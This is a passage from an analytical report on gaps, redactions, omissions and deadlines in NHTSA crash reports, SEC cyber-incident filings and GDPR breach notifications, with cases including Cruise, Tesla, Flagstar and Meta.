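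If companies still left the severity unknown in 75 percent of their first reports, as they did for Level 2 vehicles in 2022, 2,778 of the 3,704 reports would start without a severity. Even if each of the 333 updates supplied a missing one, 2,445 reports, or 66 percent, would still lack it. The current share may be much lower than in 2022, but the 9 percent update rate can't show that.

Companies also have to update only the reports they file on the five-day deadline, not the monthly reports they file on less serious ADS crashes. NHTSA expects 2,615 monthly reports a year, almost half of all first reports on ADS crashes. If a company later learns that one of these less serious crashes did twice as much damage as it thought, it generally doesn't have to tell NHTSA.

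In one monthly report, from January 2026, the driverless-car company Avride said that one of its cars had hit a fixed object while driving straight ahead in clear weather. Avride reported no injuries, tows or air bag deployments. The report, reproduced on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, looks complete and may well be. It is still at version 1, but that isn't evidence either way, because Avride had no general duty to update it.

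A company must update a five-day report only when it has materially new information in one of nine fields. These include the severity and the narrative, but not the weather, the road surface or the speed. A company that later learns the road was icy would have to file an update only if it considered this a material change to the narrative.

It is hard to tell from older reports whether the rate has changed. Of the 3,773 filings in Jang's ADS files, 437 are not the latest version of a report, so at most 13 percent of the reports had an update, well above NHTSA's 4 percent. But until June 2025, when NHTSA dropped the rule along with the one-day report, companies had to file some updates on a fixed schedule even if they had learned nothing new, so some of these updates may have changed nothing.

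The number of unknown answers that companies later fill in would be more useful. If 100 first reports lack a severity and 80 later gain one, the updates are filling most of the gaps. If only five do, most of the gaps are permanent, even though the low number of updates might make the first reports look complete.

### Redacted narratives

Companies can claim confidentiality for only three answers: the narrative, the automation version and whether the vehicle was within its design conditions. NHTSA replaces the hidden text with a marker that mentions confidential business information. For the version, the older files also have separate columns for "unknown" and for a confidentiality claim, so a program can easily tell the two apart.

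A redaction can hide the fact that a company didn't know the answer. A company can answer "Yes", "No, see Narrative" or "Unknown, see Narrative" when reporting whether the vehicle was within its design conditions. If it claims confidentiality, the public can't tell which it chose. Redacting the narrative also makes other fields less useful. When a company enters "Other, see Narrative" for the pre-crash movement, the reader needs the narrative to find out what the vehicle was doing.

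NHTSA instructs companies to bracket the specific passages they consider confidential and to keep their claims narrow. The marker means that the company has claimed confidentiality, whether or not NHTSA has examined and accepted the claim. A company can therefore keep a whole narrative out of the public file at least until NHTSA rules on its claim.

Tesla has redacted 99.9 percent of its crash narratives, according to Electrek. Since Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 crashes, that rate would leave about four narratives that the public can read. Electrek also found that Tesla redacts the other two fields in virtually all its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

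The figure is Electrek's own count, from an article highly critical of Tesla. Electrek also writes that the rate has held "every single year since 2019". That must refer to the years the crashes happened, because NHTSA didn't receive its first report under the order until July 2021.

Anyone can check the figure by taking the latest version of each Tesla report and counting the narratives that contain only the marker. Counting confidentiality claims instead would overstate the figure for companies that redact only a sentence or two, because the files flag partial and full redactions the same way.

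Fully redacted narratives seem to be much rarer in the ADS files. Jang excluded only 15 of 2,668 crashes because the narrative was too short to use. But IIHS, which also worked with reports on driverless vehicles, asked NHTSA to ban the redaction of entire narratives.

Readers can learn a good deal from the fields that remain public. Electrek compares the town, month, time, vehicle and speed in Tesla's reports with local news stories about fatal crashes. By 15 October 2026, it had matched nine crashes. In one, in Clute, Texas, a car left the road and hit a pool in a park, and the police suspected a medical episode. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged and that the car was travelling at 104 mph.

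These matches are persuasive but not certain. Electrek looks for the only fatal crash that fits the town and the month, so an error in either field could lead it to the wrong crash. Because Tesla hides the software version, Electrek also has to guess from the car's movements whether the driver was using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving. NHTSA defines the time of the crash as local time, but Electrek found that Tesla enters it in UTC, so a crash at 9 p.m. in Texas in summer would appear in the file as 2 a.m.

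NHTSA can read the full narratives, so Tesla's redactions don't prevent it from spotting a defect, but they make it very hard for anyone else to check the agency's work. NHTSA told commenters that the law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more. An answer of "unknown" is a problem for the agency too. It can ask the company for more, but by then the evidence may be gone.

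## Telling what the filer did not know from what it left out

A redaction leaves a marker in the public file, but when a company never mentions a fact, readers can't tell whether it didn't know the fact or chose not to report it. They have reason to wait for the follow-up report if the company didn't know, but to doubt the rest of the filing if it withheld the fact.

### A test for gaps

Three questions help to tell the two apart:

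- What did the filer hold on the date it filed?
- Did the form ask for it?
- Did a later report add it without any new discovery?

A gap in a filing is an omission if the filer knew the fact and the form asked for it, and a genuine unknown if the filer did not know the fact, however serious it turns out to be. A filer that leaves out something the form does not ask for breaks no rule about the form's contents, although a US listed company can still mislead investors this way.

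Outsiders rarely see a company's internal records, so they often have to infer what information it had from its later reports. If a follow-up report adds a fact and the company learned nothing new between the two reports, it must already have had that fact when it filed the first one.

Suppose the invented taxi company's video shows its taxi hitting the parked van, then rolling on and scraping a second car. Engineers watched the video on 2 June, but the narrative filed on 6 June ends with the first impact.

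| Gap | Held when filing? | Asked for? | Added later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report: passenger's injury | No, the company heard on 9 June | Yes | Yes, after the news from the hospital | Unknown |
| Crash report: second car | Yes, on video | Yes | Yes, from the same video | Omission |
| Data-breach notification: how the intruder got in | Only in logs that nobody had read | Yes | Yes, after forensic work | Unknown, unless the company was slow to look |
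| Form 8-K: number of customers | Yes, about 140,000 | Not specifically | No | Left out, but not necessarily against the rule |

It isn't always clear what a company "held", because engineers may know something that the people writing the filing do not. According to the SEC's case against the software company Blackbaud, as described in Jones Day's *SEC Fines Company $3 Million for Allegedly Misleading Cyberattack Disclosures* (2023), staff soon found that an early statement about the attack was inaccurate but did not tell the senior managers responsible for disclosure. Blackbaud's next quarterly report described the loss of sensitive data as something that might happen. It makes sense for the test to count a fact as held once anyone working on the incident knows it, and to treat unread data as a separate case.

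The date of an event does not show when the company learned of it. V.F. wrote in its January 2024 amendment that it believed it had removed the attacker on 15 December, three days before its first report. V.F. may have reached this belief only in January, so the removal's absence from the first report does not show that V.F. left out something it knew.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

The clearest omission in the crash reports came from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. The car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was trying to pull over, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi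 debacle*.

At the time, companies had to report such a crash within one day and file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement it signed with Cruise in September 2024, describes what Cruise supplied.

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Did it cover the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, before the first report | Video of the crash and what followed | Yes |
| 3 October | One-day report | No |
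| 11 October | Ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | Updated report | Yes |

The video shows what information Cruise had when it filed. The dragging also fell within the form's instructions for the narrative, which call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The November report described movements that the October video had already captured. The answers to all three questions show that Cruise had the information about the dragging and left it out of both earlier reports.

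The ten-day report is harder to excuse than the first. A company that has to file within a day might write its narrative before everyone involved has seen the video, but Cruise had another eight days before the second report and still described nothing that happened after the car's initial stop.

Cruise could fairly say that it had not hidden the evidence from NHTSA. Its account comes from a review that it paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to conduct, and whose conclusions it accepted. As Welch reported, the review found that Cruise had not intentionally deceived regulators. Its staff meant to play the full video in meetings with officials and let it "speak for itself", so they never said that the car had dragged the woman. In some meetings, connection problems kept the video from playing. The review blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings,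 and called Cruise's initial disclosures inadequate.

An incomplete written report is still incomplete if the filer also hands over a video. An official searching the narratives for cars that moved after hitting someone would not have found this crash, and the public files contain narratives but no videos. Cruise's approach also relied on every official watching the relevant few seconds of the video.

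Even so, the incomplete report worked as a warning. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October, more than two weeks before Cruise described the dragging in writing. According to its closing record, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation followed two crash reports involving pedestrians, including one on the 2 October crash, and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

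NHTSA opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the defect that led to Cruise's 7 November recall concerned what the cars did after a collision. The October narratives had left that part out. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise stated that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was after the 2 October collision. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

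In the consent order, NHTSA asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports, but the order does not list this as an agreed fact. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and the order does not explain the amount. Each day of failing to do what the law requires counts as a separate violation. The one-day report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million. The match may be a coincidence, but the penalty was not a small fraction of what NHTSA could have demanded for two incomplete reports.

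In the criminal case that followed in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge later if the company keeps to the terms. That admission is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that nobody meant to deceive regulators. The test for omissions has the same result either way, because it doesn't depend on why Cruise left out the dragging.

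Cruise also reviewed its past reports and amended four of them to add details about its driving system's role. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and nobody had discovered anything new about these crashes. NHTSA's numbering now lists the amended reports as version 2 or 3, so someone counting versions would take them for ordinary updates.

### Flagstar and the word "access"

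The opening section was wrong about Flagstar. It described a Form 8-K from January 2021 and an amendment two weeks later, but the SEC's case concerns an attack that began months later, on 22 November 2021.

The attack lasted until 25 December. The attacker stole the personal data of about 1.5 million people on 3 and 4 December, according to the SEC's order, quoted in the NYU Securities Enforcement Empirical Database. American Banker's *Flagstar to pay $3.5M for misleading about 2021 cyberattack* reports that the attacker also encrypted about 30 percent of the bank's workstations and servers and disrupted its mortgage business. Flagstar paid $1 million in Bitcoin for a promise to delete the stolen data.

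The SEC (2024) found fault with three statements that Flagstar made afterwards:

- In its annual report of 1 March 2022, Flagstar wrote that cyberattacks "may interrupt our business or compromise the sensitive data of our customers".
- In a notice to customers on 17 June 2022, it described unauthorised "access" to its network and customer data.
- In its quarterly report of 9 August 2022, it again wrote of access.

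Flagstar had the missing facts by the summer. It knew by March that the stolen data included customers' personal information, and in early June it put the number of people affected at about 1.5 million. It also knew in March that an attack had interrupted its business three months earlier. The word "access" was true but incomplete, because it covers both viewing a file and copying it.

It is less clear that the form called for these facts. Item 1.05 did not exist yet, and the passage in the annual report was a list of risks, which describes what might go wrong. The SEC argued that a company misleads investors if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. That argument is contested. *SEC Caps 2024 with Another Cyber Enforcement Action*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that a court had dismissed similar claims earlier in 2024 in the SEC's case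 against the software company SolarWinds.

A later report doesn't show what the filer knew either, because the SEC's summary mentions no filing in which Flagstar supplied the missing facts. Investors reading the bank's reports in order would have had no reason to suspect a gap. The SEC had to investigate to find out what the bank knew. Flagstar paid $3.55 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

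According to Morrison Foerster, the people who decided on Flagstar's disclosures had received regular updates on the attack, unlike their counterparts at Blackbaud. The SEC instead criticised the bank's policies for giving too little guidance on how to judge whether an incident was material.

The SEC brought a simpler case in January 2025 against Ashford, which provides services to hotels. After an attack in September 2023, Ashford wrote that it had completed its investigation and had "not identified that any customer information was exposed", as quoted in *Cybersecurity* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. According to the SEC, the exposed files included images of customers' driving licences and bank account numbers. Ashford agreed to pay more than $115,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Settles With Hotel Manager Over Cyberattack Data Breach* (2025).

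Once a company announces that its investigation is complete, readers no longer have a reason to assume it is still looking for the missing facts. The SEC also alleged that Ashford "knew or should have known" about the customer data. That wording covers both what the company knew and facts in files that it had but did not check properly.

### What Meta could have told the Irish regulator

European regulators can penalise a filer directly for what a notification leaves out, because Article 33(3) of the GDPR lists what it must contain. In September 2018, attackers used a flaw in Facebook's video uploader to get into about 29 million accounts, roughly 3 million of them in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA). Facebook's Irish company, now called Meta Platforms Ireland, notified the Irish Data Protection Commission on 28 September.

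The Irish Data Protection Commission took more than six years to decide the case. In December 2024, it found that the notification lacked information that Meta "could and should have included" about the nature of the breach, the categories of people and data affected, and the likely consequences, according to its summary of the decisions, *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*.

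The Commission's summary doesn't list the number of people affected as a missing item. This is unsurprising, because a controller can usually describe the people and data affected well before it can count them.

The phrase "could and should" covers two of the test's questions. Meta could have included the information because it was available, and should have done so because Article 33(3) required it. The Commission did not need a follow-up report to reach this conclusion.

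Meta's fines came to €251 million, but most of that had nothing to do with the notification.

| Infringement | Fine |
|---|---|
| Incomplete notification, Article 33(3) | €8 million |
| No record of the breach made at the time, Article 33(5) | €3 million |
| Weak protection built into the system, Article 25(1) | €130 million |
| Access to more data than necessary by default, Article 25(2) | €110 million |

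The €3 million fine is the smallest, but it is directly relevant to the test because a record made at the time is the best evidence of what the controller knew when it filed. Without one, the regulator has to reconstruct this from emails and memories years later. If companies could avoid questions about their notifications by keeping no record, they would have a good reason not to keep one.

A notification that Twitter sent the same regulator a few months later had a gap of the permitted kind. Twitter had found a bug that made some users' protected tweets public. When the form asked how many people were affected, Twitter answered on 8 January 2019 that it was still investigating and would supply the number later. Eight days later it reported 88,726 affected users in the EU and EEA, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020).

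Twitter had openly marked the number as missing and then supplied it, which is how phased reporting should work, although the Commission had to prompt it with a letter on 11 January about information missing from the form. The updated figure was still incomplete because the bug dated from November 2014, but the available logs only let Twitter identify users affected since September 2017. Twitter said so and added that it believed the bug had affected more people. A reader could therefore tell from the notification that the full number would never be known.

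The Commission investigated whether Twitter had notified in time and kept proper records, not the open answer about numbers. Twitter had received the bug report on 26 December and said it had not recognised how serious the bug was until 3 January.

### Tesla's late crash reports

A complete report can also arrive months late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after identifying many reports on crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

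Tesla says it filed late because its systems had not alerted it to the crashes. Cruise, by contrast, filed on time but left out something it knew. NHTSA's audit is partly meant to establish whether Tesla's account is true. It covers the cause and extent of the delays and what Tesla has done about them (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*).

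NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports that may have been filed late, about 3 percent of the nearly 4,000 crashes Tesla has reported. All 123 are first versions, and many have consecutive or nearly consecutive report numbers, which is consistent with Tesla filing them in batches.

For each report, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash. The public files don't show those dates, and the case largely depends on them because the deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. Tesla had listed the source of some reports as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what employees had done to find these crashes and when an employee first heard about each one.

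The letter also raises two possible causes, which differ in whether Tesla held the data. Some cars may have had faulty communication modules and never sent it. Or the data may have reached Tesla while a database or its search tools were out of order, so Tesla held it without anyone knowing, much like a company with unread logs. In the second case, NHTSA would have to decide whether data on a server counts as notice if no employee has seen it. If it doesn't, a company could put off its deadlines by being slow to check its data.

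Neither cause would explain a failure to report a customer's complaint. In September, NHTSA wrote that it had received allegations of crashes, made through consumer claims, that Tesla might not have reported, and asked for a list of them. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not confirm, and why it had not reported one fatal crash covered in the press. Under NHTSA's order, an allegation is enough to start the reporting deadline running, so if Tesla had received a complaint that met the reporting criteria, missing telemetry would not excuse a failure to report it.

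The revised letter moved Tesla's deadline from 6 to 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, closed the audit or imposed a penalty since then. The letter gives the legal maximum penalty for a related series of daily violations as about $139 million. Until NHTSA reaches a conclusion, the data-collection fault remains Tesla's unconfirmed explanation.

### Do penalties make first reports vaguer?

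If regulators penalise companies for what they write in the first weeks after an incident, companies may write less, since a vague statement seldom needs correcting. Lawyers who read about Flagstar or Ashford might reasonably advise their clients to say as little as the rules allow.

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed similar penalties in October 2024, when the SEC settled with four companies over how they had described intrusions linked to compromised SolarWinds software. One of the companies, the email security provider Mimecast, had disclosed in Forms 8-K that the attackers had accessed encrypted customer credentials, that it had reset those credentials, and that it had found no evidence of access to customers' emails or archives. The SEC objected that Mimecast had not disclosed how many customers the attack affected or how much of its code the attackers had taken.

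The dissenting commissioners thought Mimecast had disclosed enough because its filings, read as a whole, gave investors the big picture. They relied on the SolarWinds court's view that "perspective and context are critical" in deciding whether a Form 8-K misleads, according to *Dissenting Commissioners Criticize SEC's Latest Cybersecurity Disclosure Cases*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. They argued that the SEC was judging a victim's wording in hindsight and asking for details that investors did not need.

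The SEC answered that it had penalised companies for leaving out important facts they knew when they filed. One example, according to Skadden's *Recent SEC Cyber-Related Enforcement Actions Emphasize the Importance of Robust Disclosure Controls* (2024), is that a nation-state was probably behind an attack. Mimecast had learned in January 2021 that the attackers had taken large parts of its code and a database of encrypted login details for 31,000 customers, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Avaya, another of the four, wrote that an attacker had accessed a limited number of its emails. By then it knew that the attacker had also accessed at least 145 files, some containing passwords and security procedures, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*.

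The SEC has the better argument on Avaya, because a reader told only about a few emails would misjudge what the attacker had reached. Mimecast is a closer case, because the company had disclosed the stolen credentials, which were the most worrying fact for its customers. It is a matter of judgement whether investors also needed the number of customers and the share of the code.

The two sides disagreed mainly over what Mimecast had to disclose, not over what it knew. Such disagreements are likely when a company writes free text under a general duty not to mislead. Cruise had much less room to argue, because NHTSA expressly asked for post-crash details on its form. A company can predict a penalty more easily when it knows exactly which questions it must answer.

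Peirce and Uyeda worried that companies would fill their Item 1.05 filings with immaterial details, or report immaterial incidents, to avoid being second-guessed. They didn't predict vaguer reports either. Both problems could happen at once if some companies padded their reports while others followed the lawyers' advice and trimmed theirs.

The filings don't establish which effect is stronger. Greenberg Traurig found that later Item 1.05 reports contained more about systems and data than those from early 2024, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But many of the reports it read were filed before or soon after the October 2024 penalties, and any effect of the penalties would be hard to separate from that year's shift to Item 8.01.

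These cases give companies less reason to be vague than the objection implies. Flagstar and Avaya were penalized for wording that was too mild, Cruise for silence, and Meta for a notification that contained too little. None was penalized for an honest estimate that later turned out to be wrong. A company that wrote "about 140,000 people, still under review" would have been safer than one that knew the number and mentioned only "access".

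A company can safely say it is still investigating as long as that is true, so it may prefer not to learn the facts too quickly. Regulators can weaken that incentive by requiring a record of what the company knew, as the GDPR does, or by holding it responsible for what it should have known, as the SEC did with Ashford.

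## Setting the deadline: what regulators changed after reading early reports

Regulators can also change the deadline. NHTSA gave companies more time in 2025, the European Commission has proposed doing the same, and banking associations want the SEC to drop its four-day deadline. In both American debates, companies have argued that rushed reports contain mistakes. That is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect.

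### NHTSA's move from one day to five

Until June 2025, a company had one day to report a crash to NHTSA if someone died or went to hospital, or if the crash involved a vulnerable road user. It then had to file an update within ten days, even if it had learned nothing new. Cruise filed on this schedule.

| | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update within ten days | Five days |
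| Air bag deployment or tow-away, with none of the above | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways count only for ADS |
| Other updates | Any materially new information | Materially new information in nine fields |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) give several reasons for the change. To meet a one-day deadline, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often did not follow up on a report for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash, so the agency didn't need the report to learn about it.

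Commenters had told NHTSA that the one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely. The agency mentions this argument but concludes only that a five-day deadline would reduce the burden and still give it prompt enough notice. It doesn't claim to have found more errors in one-day reports, and it gives no count of errors.

NHTSA's old schedule largely followed the model of a quick alert and a fuller report later. The agency dropped it partly because the alerts arrived before staff were ready to act on them. A very short deadline is worthwhile only if the regulator reads the reports just as quickly.

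Companies' direct contacts with NHTSA are a weaker reason for the change. They worked in Cruise's case, where the company supplied its video before it filed anything. But NHTSA says only that most companies get in touch, and its order doesn't require them to. A company with something to hide is probably the least likely to do so. These contacts also leave no record in the public crash files. The deadline change delayed outsiders' access to those files only slightly, however, because NHTSA publishes them just once a month.

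NHTSA assumes that a report takes two hours to prepare: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. Companies therefore need the five days to let facts come in and to avoid Sunday work, rather than to write the report. NHTSA expects its analysts to screen three quarters of the reports in about 15 minutes each, which is enough time to spot a worrying crash but not to investigate it.

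NHTSA expects companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. The longer deadline accounts for only part of the reduction, because the agency also dropped duplicate reports, monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and some questions.

NHTSA did not extend the deadline beyond five days because "valuable information could be lost". For example, a garage may repair the car, or a shop's security camera may record over the footage. This risk is a reason to require early notice but not a detailed report, since a two-line filing on the fifth day is enough for NHTSA to ask for the footage.

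The new rule on updates may delay important facts more than the new deadline does. The invented taxi company learns on 9 June that its passenger went to hospital. Under the old order, it would probably have had until 10 June to report this, with another update due nine days later. Now it has until 15 July. NHTSA could receive the most serious fact about the crash five weeks later than before, although the company can send it sooner.

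### What commenters asked for in 2026

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for another three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the extension but wanted changes, and the agency kept the order as it was.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. If a company heard about a crash on a Friday, this would move its deadline from Wednesday to the following Friday. NHTSA replied that companies can file early to avoid a weekend deadline and add information later. The agency also refused to drop Level 2 systems from the order, because reports on them had contributed to numerous investigations.

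Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported the extension and took no position on the move from one day to five. It was more concerned about redacted narratives and about when the deadline starts to run. It cited Ford, whose BlueCruise driver-assistance system was involved in two fatal crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company.

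Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to send information about crashes. The difference between one day and five is small next to delays of two weeks and a month. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data or monitor its vehicles' performance be required to identify and report crashes.

NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying it already covers information from any source and in any form. That definition would stop a company from ignoring a newspaper story, but it doesn't address the point about Ford, which apparently had no information from any source until the social media post. One argument against the proposal is that carmakers might have to search data from millions of private cars for signs of a crash, which would take far more than two hours per report. NHTSA could return to the question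 soon, because it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### The European proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 33 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have 96 hours to notify the authority instead of 72, and they would have to notify only if a breach was likely to put people at high risk. Currently, they must notify unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Controllers already have to warn the people affected when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, so one test would cover both duties.

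The Commission wanted to reduce controllers' paperwork and let the authorities concentrate on serious breaches. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both changes in a joint opinion in February 2026, even though the authorities would hear about fewer breaches, and later. They expected the changes to save organisations a good deal of work without weakening the protection of individuals.

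The extra day would make only a modest difference. The taxi company's notification would be due at 10:00 on Saturday 6 June instead of Friday. The company might use the time to remove duplicate entries from its count of 140,000 people, but it would probably not find out how the intruder got in.

The higher threshold matters more because it changes what a controller should do when it doesn't know how serious a breach is. Suppose a shop loses a USB key with an unencrypted list of customers' names and email addresses. Under the current test, the shop would struggle to call a risk unlikely, so it should notify the authority. Under the proposed test, it would have to notify only if a high risk was likely, and it could reasonably decide that one wasn't.

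A controller that is still investigating an attack could use the same reasoning to delay notifying the authority, which would work against phased notification. Controllers would still have to keep a record of every breach, so an authority could check their decisions later, but only if it learned of the breach.

However, authorities receive many reports they can't do much with. In Guernsey, as described earlier, about one report in five did not meet even the existing threshold. If an authority investigates only a few percent of notifications, it may protect people better by reading fewer of them properly.

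Both changes would make comparisons with earlier years harder. Many misdirected emails would no longer be counted, so hacks, whose first reports have more gaps, would make up a larger share of the total. First reports might therefore look less complete after the reform, even if the extra day helped. More notifications would also count as on time even if nobody filed sooner, because one sent after 80 hours would now meet the deadline.

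None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so the 72-hour deadline continued to apply in early December.

### The petition against Item 1.05

Four banking associations and SIFMA, which represents securities firms, have asked for a more drastic change, with no fixed deadline for telling investors. They petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025, in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). They repeated the request in April 2026 in a letter on the SEC's wider review of its disclosure rules, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

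Their best argument is about public disclosure rather than speed. Financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents. A confidential report lets the government warn other likely victims before the attacker knows the attack has been detected. A public filing made during an attack tips off the attacker and may attract others who see that the company's defences are already stretched.

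Banks can evidently report quickly when the report is short and confidential. If the SEC keeps its separate rules on describing cyber risks, the associations want it to use the bank regulators' definition of a reportable incident. The regulators' rule requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred.

The SEC's rule lets companies delay disclosure in a few cases, but the associations consider the procedure too narrow and complex. A company that wants a delay must promptly contact the FBI or another agency and supply details while it is still working out what happened. Officials then have to decide before the four business days run out. AT&T obtained two delays this way, so the procedure can work for a large company, but a small one may not have the lawyers to handle it.

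The associations' evidence on extortion is weaker. They argue that ransomware groups threaten to report victims to the SEC, and cite a complaint that the group AlphV filed against the software company MeridianLink in November 2023. Item 1.05 did not take effect until the following month, so MeridianLink had no duty to file under it. The case shows that criminals will use disclosure rules as a threat, but they may still be able to do so after a repeal, because companies would still have a general duty not to mislead investors.

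The filing numbers don't show that Item 1.05 is unnecessary either. SIFMA and the other associations point out that cyber filings under the item more than halved in 2025, while companies made about 50 under Item 8.01 after the SEC staff's statement of May 2024. But the staff had asked companies to use Item 8.01 for incidents they had not found material. The shift shows that companies followed this advice, which is not evidence that they would report a material incident promptly without a requirement.

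The associations predict that without the deadline, companies would give "more accurate and contextualized disclosure once the materiality analysis is complete", but they cite no study. They also overlook that the SEC's deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material. A company can take three weeks to decide, as long as the delay is reasonable.

The argument is stronger when an attack is so damaging that the company knows on the first morning that it is material. The company then has to file within four business days while knowing very little else, though it can describe the impact later in an amendment.

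Two SEC commissioners objected to the rule when the agency adopted it in 2023. Hester Peirce warned that it could produce vague and misleading disclosures. Mark Uyeda complained that companies would have to keep reassessing an incident after filing, which they don't have to do after announcing a merger (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025, *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules*).

Peirce seems to have been partly right about vagueness, since some filings contain little more than a statement that an investigation is under way. Uyeda's point counts in favour of the rule as much as against it. A merger announcement is usually complete when the company makes it, but a report on a four-day-old cyberattack isn't, so investors need the amendment to learn how the attack ended.

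The main reason to keep Item 1.05 is that investors can't read confidential reports. The associations reply that investors could rely on regular financial reports and Item 8.01, but Item 8.01 is voluntary and regular reports can be months away. A company that decides in July that an attack was material must now disclose it within four business days. Without Item 1.05, it might wait for its quarterly report in November.

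The wait could become even longer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026). If the SEC adopted that proposal and also repealed Item 1.05, the company in this example might not have to tell investors until its annual report early the next year. *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), by the consultancy RANE, adds that even without a repeal, weaker enforcement of the rule could lead some companies to spend less on security.

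The associations' fallback request is more promising because it would not make investors wait. If the SEC keeps Item 1.05, the associations want it to confirm that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers what companies write about an incident's scope, impact and repair. In the first week, a company could then estimate its likely losses with less fear of a lawsuit if the estimate proved wrong. The protection would not cover a false statement about what had already happened, so it would not have helped Ashford.

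The SEC has not acted on the petition so far, and its web page for the petition, *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, lists no decision. Anagnosti and Llewellyn point out that to repeal the rule, the SEC would have to publish a proposal, take comments and explain why it no longer accepts the findings behind the rule. An attempt in Congress to overturn the rule had already failed.

The SEC's general direction favours the associations. It dropped separate proposed cyber rules for investment advisers in June 2025, and in January 2026 it announced a broad effort to cut immaterial disclosure, described in Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). But the items Cleary Gottlieb lists from the SEC's 2026 agenda do not mention Item 1.05. A general disclosure proposal planned for October could have covered it, although the agenda's dates are not binding.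 In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure of executives' pay. It does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05 by early December, so companies still have to file.

### Does more time make a first report more accurate?

No published study appears to test whether allowing more time produces better reports. The commenters who told NHTSA that haste causes errors, and the banks that promised the SEC better reports later, were relying on experience and common sense, and they may well be right. But people tend to conflate completeness with accuracy. A later report is very likely to be fuller, but it is less certain to be more accurate, because a fuller report contains more statements that could be wrong.

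The cases in earlier sections suggest that how much extra time improves a first report depends on what information is missing. Twitter needed eight days to count the affected users it could identify, so a ten-day deadline would have produced a better first report than a three-day one. Change Healthcare needed almost a year to reach a realistic count, so no workable deadline would have been long enough. Companies that amended their Item 1.05 filings typically took about four weeks, which suggests that a few more days would not have settled most of their open questions.

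More time doesn't help when a company already knows a fact and leaves it out. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. A longer deadline can even make a report worse if witnesses forget details or the company uses the time to remove awkward ones.

Researchers could use NHTSA's files to test directly what extra time adds to a report. For the most serious crashes before June 2025, companies filed one report within a day and another within ten days. Comparing the two versions field by field would take little effort. The extra time made a report more complete if an answer replaced "Unknown", and probably made it more accurate if one answer replaced another.

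The 2025 amendment allows a second test because it changed the deadline for some crashes and not for others. The deadline stayed at five days for crashes in which an air bag deployed but nobody died or went to hospital and no vulnerable road user was involved. Changes in the reports of those crashes can show how much the other reports would have changed without the new deadline.

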